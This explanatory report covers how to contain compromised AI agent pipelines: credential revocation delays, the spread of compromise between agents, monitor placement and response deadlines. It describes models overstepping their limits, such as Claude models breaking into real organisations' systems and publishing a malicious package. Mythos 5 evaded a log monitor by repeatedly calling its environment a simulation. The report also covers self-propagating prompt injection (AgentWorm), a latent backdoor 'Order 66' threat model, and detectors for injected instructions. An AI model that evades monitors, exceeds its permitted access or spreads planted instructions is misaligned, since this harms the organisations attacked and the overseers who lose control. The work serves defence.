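In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in four other countries took this position in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". It also advises them to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the invoice company shouldn't let its agents pay suppliers.

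The total harm from a compromise is roughly the harm per minute multiplied by the number of minutes it lasts. Faster detection shortens the compromise. Limiting what agents can reach lowers the harm per minute, so a company with tightly limited agents can respond more slowly for the same total harm. The agencies also want monitoring and human approval. They give no timings or measurements, so their order of priorities rests on judgement.

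### What each limit buys

The guidance recommends giving each agent the fewest permissions its task requires and withdrawing extra rights as soon as a subtask ends. In the invoice fraud, the damage depended on the bookkeeper's permission to change bank details. Without that permission, a hijacked reader could still get wrong amounts into the ledger, but the payer would send the money to the real supplier. The company would then have as long as it needed to find the false account number. At Hugging Face, a narrow credential similarly stopped one of the agents from going further.

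Separate credentials mainly shorten reaction time. If all four agents share a key, an administrator must cut off all four to stop one, and may hesitate to do so. *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns that revoking a shared role's sessions denies access to everyone using it and can destroy unsaved work. AWS can also block a single session and leave the others running, according to *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. That helps only if the administrator knows which session belongs to the compromised agent.

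Network segments separate groups of systems, so an intruder needs another weakness or credential to get from one group to the next. The guidance describes a hypothetical customer-support agent that uses another company's scheduling tool. An attacker who compromises the tool reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds, because nothing separates them from the support agent. Segmentation delays an attacker until they find a way across, but it doesn't stop a false account number carried in the agents' normal output.

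Restrictions on outbound traffic limit where an agent can send data. The agent that reads email needs to reach only the mailbox, and the agent that makes payments needs only the bank. The network has to enforce these restrictions, because an agent's instructions can be wrong about what it can reach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recounts Anthropic's July 2026 report that its models had compromised real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the connection open. One model published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour.

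Isolated execution means running an agent in a sandbox that the company discards after each job. If the agent that reads invoices gets a new sandbox for each one, any change it makes to its own settings after being hijacked lasts two minutes at most. Discarding the sandbox would not remove the false account number, because the agent would already have passed it on.

Caps on spending and activity limit the loss. If the payer can send at most $10,000 a day to recently added accounts, an undetected fraud can cost $210,000 over three weeks. If the cap is instead $10,000 in total until a clerk confirms the account, the loss can't exceed $10,000, however long detection takes. The agencies also recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks.

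Quarantining shared memory delays the effect of one agent's notes on other agents. If the company holds notes based on emails for 24 hours before other agents can read them, staff have a day to find a false one. The company can also ban some kinds of notes. For example, an agent that has read a supplier's email has no reason to record that a colleague approved a payment.

### How long a revoked credential keeps working

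Halting an agent doesn't stop an attacker who has copied its credentials from using them. The administrator also has to revoke the credentials, which can take longer than it appears to.

Agents often use access tokens, temporary passes they show to each service. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without asking the issuer whether the token is still valid. AARC's *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes*, guidance for research organisations, notes that in practice nobody can revoke such tokens. It recommends a default lifetime of one hour and a minimum of 15 minutes.

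If revocation doesn't reach a token, and the stop comes at a random point in the token's life, half of that life remains on average. A one-hour token then leaves the thief 30 minutes of access, or 150 steps at twelve seconds each, and a 15-minute token leaves 7.5 minutes, or about 37 steps. A thief who can request a new one-hour token every few minutes always has almost the full hour left, so the company also has to block new tokens.

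Microsoft tried short token lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk. It now uses "continuous access evaluation", in which the system that issues tokens sends other services a message when they should stop accepting one. This usually works almost immediately but can take up to 15 minutes. Because Microsoft relies on these messages, it lets the tokens last up to 28 hours. If a message never arrived, a thief could use a stolen token for 14 hours on average.

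For programs rather than people, the feature applies only to requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's email, files and other data, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. The feature excludes managed identities, a common type of account for programs in Microsoft's cloud. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes how an administrator can cut off an application's access by marking the application as compromised, but this works only if its tokens support the feature.

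AWS's temporary credentials last one hour by default and up to twelve, and nobody can revoke them. But AWS looks up their permissions separately, as *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains, so an administrator can make a stolen credential useless by removing all its permissions.

Some credentials don't expire and work until someone deletes them. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon, who works for the security software company Aikido, tested how quickly deletion takes effect. In each of ten trials, Leon deleted a key and then sent three to five requests a second until Google's servers stopped accepting them. This took a median of about 16 minutes, and almost 23 in the longest trial. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, so a thief whose request fails can keep trying. Google tells users on screen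 that a deleted key no longer works, but it regards the delay as a known property of the system and declined to change it.

According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, which estimates how long permission changes take to have an effect, removing an account from a group usually takes longer than adding one.

| Change | Time until it takes effect | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting an AWS access key | 4 seconds | An earlier test that Leon cites |
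| Deleting a Google service account key | About 5 seconds | Leon's test |
| Deleting a newer Gemini key | About 1 minute | Leon's test |
| Deleting an older Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes | Leon's test |
| Changing a Google Cloud access policy | Typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or more | Google Cloud's estimate |
| Removing an account from a Google group | Typically several minutes, possibly hours | Google Cloud's estimate |
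| Disabling a user, with continuous access evaluation | Almost immediate, up to 15 minutes | Microsoft's estimate |
| Deleting a user of Azure DevOps, without it | Up to 1 hour | Microsoft's estimate |

The measured delays come from a few trials by security researchers and could change whenever a provider updates its systems. They still show that the type of credential matters a great deal, since the delays for two kinds of Google key differed by a factor of almost 200.

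These delays count towards reaction time. In the invoice example, an administrator revoked the payer's key at 10:15, 45 minutes after the alert. If a thief had a copy and the bank took another 23 minutes to start rejecting it, the thief could order payments until 10:38, and the reaction time would be 68 minutes. Leon advises assuming that an older Google key takes 30 minutes to delete and watching for any use of the key during that time.

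Revocation can also fail inside the company's own software. In the guidance's customer-support example, the software checks permissions only at start-up, so the agent keeps acting on an old approval. The agencies recommend checking them again at every request.

### How a compromise spreads between agents

A compromised agent may compromise others, for example by hiding instructions in messages or notes that the others read. Suppose each compromised agent contacts five others before someone stops it, and each contact has a 0.3 chance of success. It then compromises 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 new agents on average. Those compromise 2.25 more, and the tenth round adds about 58.

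With only two contacts, each agent compromises 0.6 others on average, and every round is smaller than the last. The expected total, including the first agent, is

1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

The spread of compromise from agent to agent is a branching process, which can grow without limit if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. Small changes near that threshold matter a lot. If each contact has a 30% chance of being compromised, an agent with three contacts compromises 0.9 others on average, and the expected total is ten agents, including the first. With four contacts the average is 1.2, and the expected total grows without limit.

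A compromise that grows on average can still die out by chance. Even with five contacts, the probability of this is about 32%. A company that has seen one or two compromises die out therefore can't conclude that its agents are well separated.

The number of contacts a compromised agent makes depends partly on how fast the company responds. An agent that makes one contact every ten minutes reaches five others in 50 minutes and two in 20. To keep the average number of agents each one compromises below one, the company has to stop each compromised agent within about 33 minutes. The invoice company took 75 minutes. If it halved the rate of contact, it would have about 67 minutes. If each agent could only ever reach three others, the spread would die out however slowly the company responded.

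The model assumes a large supply of agents that are not yet compromised, so it suits a fleet of hundreds better than a four-agent pipeline. It also treats each contact as an independent chance of compromise. Agents that run on the same model may all be compromised by the same message, and the spread could then be much faster than the average suggests.

A fleet-wide average can also hide a loop between two groups of agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, by Satoshi Matsuoka of Japan's RIKEN research institute, illustrates this with invented numbers for well-connected and more isolated agents.

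| Each compromised agent | New well-connected agents compromised | New isolated agents compromised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well-connected | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Within either group alone, the spread would die out, because the rates of 0.75 and 0.45 are both below one. But the two groups also compromise each other, so the total grows by a factor of about 1.092 per round. In general, if *a* and *d* are the rates within the groups, *b* and *c* are the rates between them, and both *a* and *d* are below one, the spread grows when *bc* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*). Here *bc* is 0.22 and (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) is 0.1375.

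In Matsuoka's second set of numbers, isolation and faster removal lower all four rates and bring the factor down to 0.381. A company might not need to lower all four, since reducing only the rate from isolated to well-connected agents, from 0.55 to 0.30, would bring *bc* down to 0.12, which is enough.

### Where the Order 66 analysis would cut the spread

Matsuoka's August 2026 paper examines an extreme case of spread, in which many agents carry the same hidden destructive rule and a later message activates it in all of them. Matsuoka calls this "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army of clones against its commanders.

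Six things have to be true for the attack to cause lasting damage across a fleet:

1. The agents contain the hidden rule.
2. The rule survives until the attacker needs it.
3. Something activates it.
4. The agents have the authority to act on it.
5. Valuable targets are within their reach.
6. Containment and recovery fail.

Preventing any one of these prevents the outcome. The first three are hard to rule out because a defender would have to recognise harmful meaning in model weights, notes or messages. Ordinary software can enforce limits on the other three, for instance by denying bulk deletion or by keeping backups under a separate login. Protected backups can keep a loss from becoming permanent, though they don't stop an agent from deleting the first files.

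The attack also has to reach enough agents. The rule can arrive in a tampered component that many companies install, or an attacker can plant it later in the agents' memory. In both cases, a further message must reach the whole fleet to activate the rule. Compromised agents can also pass the rule to other agents.

A defender who can't guarantee any of the six conditions has two options left. Both require blocking the spread between agents, along with either the activating message or both tampered components and planted memories. Checking every component before installation isn't enough, because an attacker can still plant the rule in an agent's memory afterwards.

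The logic is sound if those routes are the only ones, but the evidence for the scenario as a whole is much weaker. The paper contains no new experiments, and Matsuoka found no public case up to 5 August 2026 in which an attack went through all the stages. Different studies and incidents demonstrate individual stages, but Matsuoka cautions that they can't be combined as evidence for the complete attack.

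The best evidence about spread comes from AgentWorm, a laboratory study that the paper describes. Researchers sent one malicious message to an agent running on OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework. In 63% of 2,250 trials, the agent saved the instructions in its start-up settings, acted on them after a restart and passed them to other agents. Disposable sandboxes reduced the success rate to zero in the tests, while written warnings to the agents reduced it only from 65% to 37%.

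AgentWorm also showed why blocking a harmful command may not contain the compromise. When a filter stopped the agent from running the command, the agent could still keep the instructions and pass them on. Another agent with more permissions might then carry them out.

### The order of containment

When someone decides to stop a compromised pipeline, the steps usually make most sense in this order:

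1. Pause or kill the agents. Pausing preserves their working state for investigators. Killing them is safer if they might resume or start new processes.
2. Revoke their credentials, including any that they could have read.
3. Isolate the systems. Block outbound traffic and messages between agents, stop memory from synchronising, and make shared storage read-only.
4. Preserve the evidence. Copy the logs and record the exact versions of the models, instructions, tools and memory.
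5. Search for copies of the compromise in other agents, queues, settings and backups.

Copying logs can take hours, so it comes after the steps that stop further harm. Killing the agents first may erase whatever they held only in working memory, which is a reason to pause them instead if that is safe.

Matsuoka starts with revocation and isolation because these work even when nobody knows where the compromise is. This order is better for a stolen key, since the thief may not be using the company's agents. For a prompt injection in the invoice pipeline, halting four agents takes seconds and stops the payments. In both cases, revocation should start early because it may take many minutes to take effect.

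The search for copies has to go beyond the model and the conversation. In a May 2026 attack that Matsuoka describes, malware in about 323 software packages added itself to the settings of coding agents and editors. It ran again when a developer opened a new session, and looked for other projects to copy itself into. Deleting the chat history or replacing the model would not have removed it.

If one agent still has the false note in its memory after a restart, it can compromise the others again when it synchronises with them. Matsuoka therefore recommends rebuilding memory from records whose origin is known, testing the agents, and only then gradually restoring their network and messaging access.

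### What the limits cost

Companies buy agents to do work that many of these limits would prevent. An assistant is useful because it can read its user's email, files and calendar and act on them. If it can do only low-risk tasks, a simpler program might do them just as well, and the agencies suggest considering one.

Limits also get in the way of ordinary work. If an administrator disables a user by mistake, Microsoft's email service may take 35 to 40 minutes to recognise the account after it is re-enabled. Matsuoka warns that people will switch off or work around a control that blocks most legitimate tasks. In AgentWorm's survey of 82 public OpenClaw configurations, none had turned on the sandbox that stopped the attack. Some users may have found it inconvenient, but many may never have considered it, because OpenClaw leaves it off by default.

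Supporters reply that companies can widen an agent's access gradually. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks, then giving the agent more independence as evaluations support it and less after failures. They don't specify how much evidence is enough to trust an agent with a task such as paying suppliers.

The reply is convincing for the invoice pipeline, which repeats the same ten steps. Separate keys, a short list of permitted destinations and a fresh sandbox for each invoice would hardly slow it down, and requiring a clerk to confirm new bank details would delay only a few payments. The reply is less convincing for a coding or research agent, whose next task may need a website or file that nobody thought to permit. The agent's owner has to choose between frequent interruptions and broader access, and with broader access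 the harm again depends largely on how quickly someone notices the compromise.

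## How much time there is before harm becomes irreversible

To prevent lasting harm, someone has to stop a compromised agent before its first irreversible action, meaning one that staff can neither undo nor offset with a new action. A good monitor and a responsive team may be enough if an agent usually takes hours to reach that point, but if it takes seconds, only a check before the action or a limit on what the agent can affect will help. Published incidents include both fast and slow cases.

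### Schwartau's time-based security

Winn Schwartau, a security writer, set out a rule for this problem in *Time-based security explained* (1998) and in a book the following year. A defence works if

*P* > *D* + *R*

where *P* is the time the protection holds an attacker, *D* is the time needed to detect the attack, and *R* is the time needed to react.

In Schwartau's example, robbers smash a jewellery shop's window and the alarm goes off within a second. The police then need 20 seconds to analyse the call, 20 seconds to send a car, and one to four minutes to drive there. Robbers who expect the police in two minutes have 121 seconds, because an ordinary window gives no protection against a hammer. If the glass could withstand hammers for five minutes, the police would arrive before the robbers got in.

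An article in Times Higher Education in 2000 used the term "exposure time" for the period in which an intruder is free to do damage. With no protection, exposure time equals detection time plus reaction time (*D* + *R*). The article recommends faster detection and reaction, partly on the grounds that protection is "unmeasurable".

The same argument supports better monitoring of agent pipelines. A pre-action check instead increases *P*, and limiting an agent's reach reduces the damage it can do during the exposure time.

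A monitor may catch a compromise at the first step, at the fiftieth or never, so a company needs to know the probability of stopping the agent in time. The rule does not give this probability because it treats detection time as a fixed number.

### The chance of stopping in time

The compromise is step 0, and the first irreversible action would come at step *m*. After an alert, *r* more steps run before the pipeline stops. The alert is early enough to prevent the irreversible action only if it comes before step *m* − *r*.

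If the monitor has a probability *p* of catching each step, it misses all of those steps with probability (1 − *p*)^(*m* − *r*). The chance of stopping in time is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*m* − *r*)

and it is zero once *r* reaches *m*. The following figures are for *m* = 10.

| Chance of catching each step | Steps that run after the alert | Steps at which an alert is early enough | Chance of stopping in time |
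| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0 | 10 | 89% |
| 20% | 3 | 7 | 79% |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | 59% |
| 40% | 6 | 4 | 87% |
| Any | 10 or more | 0 | 0% |

If the pipeline runs six more steps after an alert, doubling the monitor's accuracy helps about as much as stopping the pipeline instantly. With ten more steps, even a perfect monitor does not help.

The invoice company is in that position if its bank can't recall payments, because the first payment goes out at step 10 and the company takes 45 minutes, or 225 steps, to react.

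The company could delay every payment by 45 minutes. The first payment would then leave at step 235, and an alert during any of the first ten steps would be early enough to stop it. With a monitor that catches 20% of steps, the chance of stopping the payment would rise from zero to 89%. In Schwartau's terms, the delay increases *P*.

### When a monitor misses the same thing repeatedly

The formula assumes that the monitor has an independent chance of detecting the compromise at each step. In practice, whatever hides one step from the monitor may also hide the next.

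Suppose a monitor catches 40% of steps in half of all compromises and none in the other half. It catches 20% of steps on average, but it is less likely to prevent the irreversible action than a monitor that catches 20% of steps in every compromise. Its chance is 50% instead of 89% if the stop is instant, and 44% instead of 59% if the reaction takes six steps. A longer run can't raise that chance above 50%, because the monitor never detects half of the compromises.

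Anthropic found a large difference of this kind when it tested a monitor on records of attacks its Claude models had carried out during cybersecurity tests. The monitor, which reviews logs after the fact, flagged about 50% of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack, but only about 1% of the actions of Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious software package.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning but left its actions, the monitor flagged about 50% of them.

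Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably not have flagged the incident, even though Mythos 5 took about 1,365 actions between reaching the internet and publishing the package. If the monitor had an independent 1% chance of catching each action, it would have about a one in a million chance of missing them all. The second stage that filters the monitor's flags may be part of the reason, but the main problem was that the same false explanation accompanied so many of the actions.

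A second monitor that reads only the actions could help here, because it wouldn't see that explanation. It would help less with Anthropic's internal research model, whose attack the monitor detected only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused.

### How many steps three agents took

Anthropic numbers the actions in these three attacks, so we can estimate *m* for real agents. In the next table, we start counting at each agent's first clear move outside the exercise.

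| Agent | First move outside the exercise | First serious harm | Steps between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Action 1,816: finds a real company's website | Action 1,841: starts downloading all users' email addresses | 25 |
| Internal research model | Action 740: starts scanning other organisations' systems | Action 772: starts breaking into them | 32 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Action 30: reaches the internet | About action 1,395: publishes the malicious package | About 1,365 |

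The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. If the actions were evenly spaced, Opus 4.7 took 7 to 25 minutes to start copying the addresses, and Mythos 5 took 7 to 25 hours to publish its package.

A team that took half an hour to respond could not have protected the email addresses, even if it had been alerted at the first wrong step. It could easily have stopped the package from being published if its monitor had detected anything wrong.

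Ordinary sign-up checks outside Anthropic caused most of Mythos 5's delay. To publish on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, the model needed an account, which required an email address. Many email providers required a phone number, and the model failed to find the money for one. It eventually found a free provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. The checks gave defenders hours to act, but they didn't stop the model.

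The step count also depends on where the compromise begins. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its assigned target before it found the real company. An alert during that period would have flagged permitted work, so those steps don't count as time to respond.

### Dated incidents

Few published incident reports include enough dates to test Schwartau's rule. The times for Nx are in US Eastern time, and those for the May 2026 intrusion are in UTC.

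| Incident | Onset | First serious harm | Discovery | Containment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Q extension, 2025 | 13 July: attacker inserts code | None: Amazon releases the code on 17 July, but it fails to run | By 23 July | By 23 July |
| Nx packages, 2025 | 24 August, about 17:00: attacker steals a publishing credential | 26 August, from 18:32: users install malicious versions | 26 August, 20:30: first report | 26 August, 22:44: registry removes the main packages |
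| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | During the same run | August 2026 | None: the run ends when its budget runs out |
| METR's agent dashboard | March 2026 | An agent reveals a secret key | About three weeks later | Immediately after discovery |
| Intrusion recorded by Sysdig | 10 May 2026, 18:23:44 | 18:24:14: attacker starts collecting credentials | Not published | Not published |
| Three other Claude incidents | April 2026 at the earliest | During the test runs | 24 July 2026 | Anthropic stops its cybersecurity tests on 23 July |

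The Amazon Q coding assistant's extension contained instructions to wipe users' computers and cloud resources. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* includes the attacker's account to the news site 404 Media. If the attacker's dates are right, Amazon had four days to find the code before releasing it. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the lack of damage to a syntax error in the malicious code. The defence failed by Schwartau's rule, and a more careful attacker could have destroyed users' data during the six days before Amazon's announcement.

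Nx is a popular tool for building software. The malicious versions collected passwords and keys from users' computers and tried to use AI coding tools there to find more files. The Nx team's timeline, published in OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), is the most complete in the table.

The attacker waited about 49 hours after stealing the credential before using it. The defenders took about 53 and a half hours to detect the compromise and react, so they were roughly four hours too late. Anyone who had noticed the theft during the attacker's wait could have cancelled the credential and prevented all the later harm.

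Once the malicious versions of Nx were public, there was almost no time left to prevent harm. Strumpflohner writes in *S1ngularity* that users install Nx about six million times a week, or almost 600 times a minute on average. Many of those installations use older versions, but even a small share using the malicious ones would have produced victims within a minute.

The first outside report came almost two hours after the first malicious release. Seven minutes after that report, the attacker published two more versions of the main package. Nobody on the team noticed the report for 88 minutes. Once a team member saw it, the registry removed the main packages within 46 minutes.

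A program could have recognised the problem at 18:32, because the malicious versions lacked the signed record of origin that Nx attached to its recent releases. The registry didn't require that record. Rejecting versions without it would have prevented the installations without anyone having to react quickly.

Anthropic took much longer to discover the January incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its test target unreachable, so it tried to end the task, but the stop command failed because of a configuration error. The model tried seven more times, then broke into another organisation's machine, collected credentials and read one person's private information.

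A working stop command might have prevented the intrusion without any monitor. Anthropic missed the run in its first review, in July, because the search left out a set of logs. After finding the run in August, the company scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

METR (2026) describes an attack on an agent dashboard that one of its researchers had put online. A flaw had silently disabled the login, so an outsider could ask an agent for its secret key. The attacker then used about $600,000 worth of AI services over three weeks. METR often runs large tests and receives many spurious errors, so the extra use didn't stand out. The key had no spending limit, and the model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so no bill drew attention to the theft.

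*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion in May in which an attacker used an AI agent to explore a victim's systems. Sysdig, a security company, recorded the intrusion to the second. It shows how little time a defender may have against a hijacked pipeline, although no pipeline was hijacked in this case.

The attacker began collecting credentials 30 seconds after entering the first machine and first used a stolen cloud key more than an hour later. After that, the attacker needed less than four minutes to find another key and log in to an internal server, and less than two minutes more to copy a database. A defender who detected only the final login would have had to respond within two minutes. Clark says the attack took under an hour, but the timestamps span almost 69 minutes.

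METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It grades each case by how far the agent overreached and how much it tried to deceive people. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44, because no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence. However, the grades don't measure whether an alert would have come in time to prevent the harm.

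The incidents in the table aren't a representative sample either. The companies chose to publish them, and both the table and the median dwell times for ordinary networks leave out compromises that nobody has discovered.

### Deadlines for different actions

The time available depends more on the type of action than on the agent's overall speed. The following estimates draw on both the incidents and the invoice example.

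| Action | Time available to prevent the first irreversible harm |
| --- | --- |
| Revealing a secret | Seconds |
| Deleting files that have no backup | Seconds |
| Copying a database | Minutes, or seconds if the agent already has access |
| Publishing malicious software | Often hours before publication, then less than a minute for a popular package |
| Sending a payment | Until the bank can no longer recall it, plus any delay the company adds |
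| Using stolen credentials | Minutes to days before the thief first uses them |
| Saving false information | Until another agent or a person acts on it, which may take minutes or days |

For the fastest actions, the compromise and the irreversible harm may be the same step. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* page, the AI investor Matt Shumer reported in July 2026 that a coding agent had accidentally deleted most of the files in his home directory. If an agent's first wrong action is to delete the only copy of something, *m* is zero. A monitor that raises an alert after the action cannot prevent the loss, however accurate it is.

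Once the agent had sent METR's key to the attacker in a reply, nobody could undo that disclosure either. Checking outgoing messages before they were sent might have caught the key, but denying the agent access to it would have protected it more reliably.

Monitoring is more likely to catch actions in time if they need preparation. Mythos 5 spent hours getting an account, and the Nx attacker held a credential for two days before using it. A company can create similar delays by requiring a waiting period before its agents publish software or pay a new account. A 45-minute hold on payments would give the clerk the same 45 minutes even if the agents ran ten times as fast. A delay helps only if the monitor can detect the preparation and someone can respond before the delay ends.

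Later harm can also cost more than the first irreversible action. METR lost control of its key immediately, but the cost of the unauthorised use built up at an average of almost $29,000 a day. If the rate was steady, discovering the theft after one day instead of three weeks would have prevented about 95% of that cost. A company that judged its monitor only by whether it prevented the first harm would count discovery after one day and discovery after three weeks as the same failure.

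### What late detection can still prevent

Changing a stolen credential makes the attacker's copy useless. In the May 2026 intrusion, about 62 minutes passed between when the attacker first collected credentials and when they first used a cloud key. Cancelling the keys in that time would have blocked the attacker's route to the database.

Nx users had longer to act. The malicious packages copied users' secrets to public pages on GitHub, the code-hosting service. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity*, GitHub took those pages down after about eight hours, by which time the attacker and others could have downloaded the contents. Starting on 28 August, about a day and a half after the Nx team published its warning, attackers used stolen GitHub credentials to make victims' private code public. Users who quickly followed the team's advice could avoid this later attack.

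Many victims didn't change their credentials in time. SC Media reports that the first attack exposed more than 2,000 secrets, and a later one affected 480 accounts and 6,700 private code repositories. Two days later, attackers exposed another 500 private repositories belonging to one organisation.

According to a SecurityWeek article republished by CISO2CISO, Wiz later found that only 5% of the stolen GitHub credentials still worked, compared with over 40% of those for npm, the registry that distributes Nx. Anyone holding a working npm credential might still have been able to publish malicious versions of its owner's software, so revoking it remained worthwhile long after the theft.

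Late detection can also stop the same harm from reaching more people. PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's package before it reached any ordinary users, as far as Anthropic could tell. The 15 systems that had already run it probably all belonged to security companies that examine new packages.

Victims may depend on someone else to discover the compromise. Anthropic discovered the July cases on 24 July and first messaged the affected organisations on 27 July, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it initially managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions, some of which may have been three months old. Without Anthropic's review, they might never have known to change their passwords or fix the weaknesses.

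Anthropic warned the organisation that Opus 4.6 attacked in January about seven months after the attack. The model had collected credentials and changed the machine's settings to make access easier. Unless someone had happened to replace those credentials and restore the settings, an attacker could still have used them when the warning was sent.

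## Where in the chain a compromise can be seen

The invoice pipeline takes ten steps to get from the hijacked reader to the first fraudulent payment. A monitor at the reader could give the company all ten steps to respond, while one at the payer would give it none. But an early monitor has less evidence, because the agents haven't done anything harmful yet.

### Five places to watch

A company can watch for a compromise at five points: the outside content its agents take in, hand-offs between agents, writes to the agents' memory, tool calls and outbound traffic. The table applies each to the invoice fraud, with each step taking twelve seconds.

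| Place | What a monitor there can detect | What it misses | Warning before the first payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intake | Hidden instructions in the email | False claims in ordinary language | Ten steps, or two minutes |
| Hand-off from reader to checker | A claimed approval or account number that conflicts with company records | False information that conflicts with nothing on record | About nine steps |
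| Memory write | A false note about the supplier | A note that looks harmless until something makes it relevant | From seconds to months, depending on when an agent uses the note |
| Tool call | The change to the supplier's bank account | A payment that matches the altered supplier file | Five steps at the change, none at the payment |
| Outbound traffic | Data going to an unfamiliar destination | The fraudulent payment, which goes through the usual bank | None |

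None of these monitors covers a stolen key that someone uses from another computer.

Detectors at intake often fail on attacks that differ from those they were trained on. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) used 461,640 attack emails from a two-phase public contest to train a detector to predict which emails would make an assistant call a tool. An F1 score of 1 means a detector finds every case without false alarms. Theirs scored 0.53 when trained and tested on random samples of the emails, but 0.08 when trained on the first phase and tested on the second.

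Intake detectors can also raise many false alarms. One of the team's detectors flagged 65% of a set of harmless messages containing words common in attacks. Adding similar harmless messages to its training data reduced that share to 0.6%.

The team had more success predicting what a tool call would contain once the assistant had made one. The F1 score for predicting whether the call used the attacker's chosen address was 0.94, even on the second phase. That score is weaker evidence for watching tool calls than it appears, because most of those calls probably used the attacker's address. The score was 0.63 on a measure that doesn't depend on how common such calls are, where guessing would score 0.5.

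Some attacks contain nothing that looks like an instruction. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking at the Boundary*, describe an agent that handled refunds for a shop. An attacker added a note to one of its tool results, claiming that an earlier refund had never reached the customer. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, found they matched, and paid $3,612.59 a second time. A monitor at intake would have had little to flag in the note, and a review after the run would have come too late to stop the payment.

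Liu and colleagues tested a model that reviews each consequential action just before it happens, along with everything the agent has read and done so far. They collected 479 successful attacks on Claude Code and Codex, 87% of which had three or more linked steps. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer, their method caught 86% of the actions that advanced an attack and wrongly blocked 6–8% of the others. In 88–89% of the attacked runs, the first action it blocked was harmful. These figures come from replaying recorded runs, and none of the attacks tried to deceive the reviewer.

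The reviewer has to decide whether outside content had a legitimate role in an action. Blocking every action that relies on such content would have blocked 84–100% of the legitimate ones, since agents need it to do their work. The reviewer often looks for other evidence that contradicts the content. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that false information presented as ordinary data can get through when nothing contradicts it. In the invoice pipeline, the contradicting evidence is gone once the bookkeeper has overwritten the old account number.

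A monitor that reads the hand-offs between agents can look for a specific kind of claim rather than for suspicious messages in general. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, the model that read the text between two agents removed the forged approval in 97% of attacked runs and nothing from clean ones. It had been instructed to look for that kind of claim. In the invoice case, it would probably remove the statement that a colleague had confirmed the change, but it would pass on the false account number.

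A monitor on outbound traffic can detect data theft whatever its cause, but only once the data is leaving. It also works poorly when the agent uses a permitted route, as OpenAI's agents did with the package server.

### How errors became harder to find

*The Hallucination Snowball* measured how detection changes along a pipeline of four agents that wrote financial analyses. A Researcher extracted figures from company filings, an Analyst calculated changes and ratios, a Writer turned these into a short report, and a Reviewer checked whether the report was consistent. Each agent received only the text the previous one produced.

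The researchers planted 346 false figures in 140 tasks, immediately after the Researcher finished. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40%, and percentages by 3–12 percentage points. They then searched for them in the output of each stage, using GPT-4o, an older model that had to judge without the correct figures, and a program that compared the numbers with the correct ones.

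| Stage | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| 2. Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| 3. Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| 4. Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The values in the last column fell 21 points in total, 13 at the first hand-off, eight at the second and none at the third.

The paper explains that the first two hand-offs changed the form of the error. In its example, the Researcher's output gives a company's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. Anyone with the filing can check that number directly. The Analyst uses it to calculate a growth rate, which a checker can verify only by working backwards to the original figures. The Writer then attributes the growth to supply-chain problems, so the error becomes part of a plausible story. The Reviewer mainly edits, which leaves the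 error about as easy to find as before.

Some of the decline may have occurred because the Writer left planted figures out of the final report. The paper counts a planted figure as surviving if neither instrument finds it in that report, so omitted figures count as surviving even though they can't mislead the reader. In a later experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, only 66% of the planted figures were still recognisable after the Writer's stage.

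A newer model would probably find more of the errors. Of the other models the researchers tried at stage 1, Qwen3.5 did best, finding 87%. They estimate it would find only 60–65% at stage 4, but they didn't test this.

These were also random factual errors, not attacks. The four models in that comparison found 71–98% of the false percentages but only 49–86% of the false dollar amounts, because a cost that is wrong by 15% often still looks reasonable. A false account number would be even harder for a model to spot, but a program that had the supplier's old account number would detect the change immediately.

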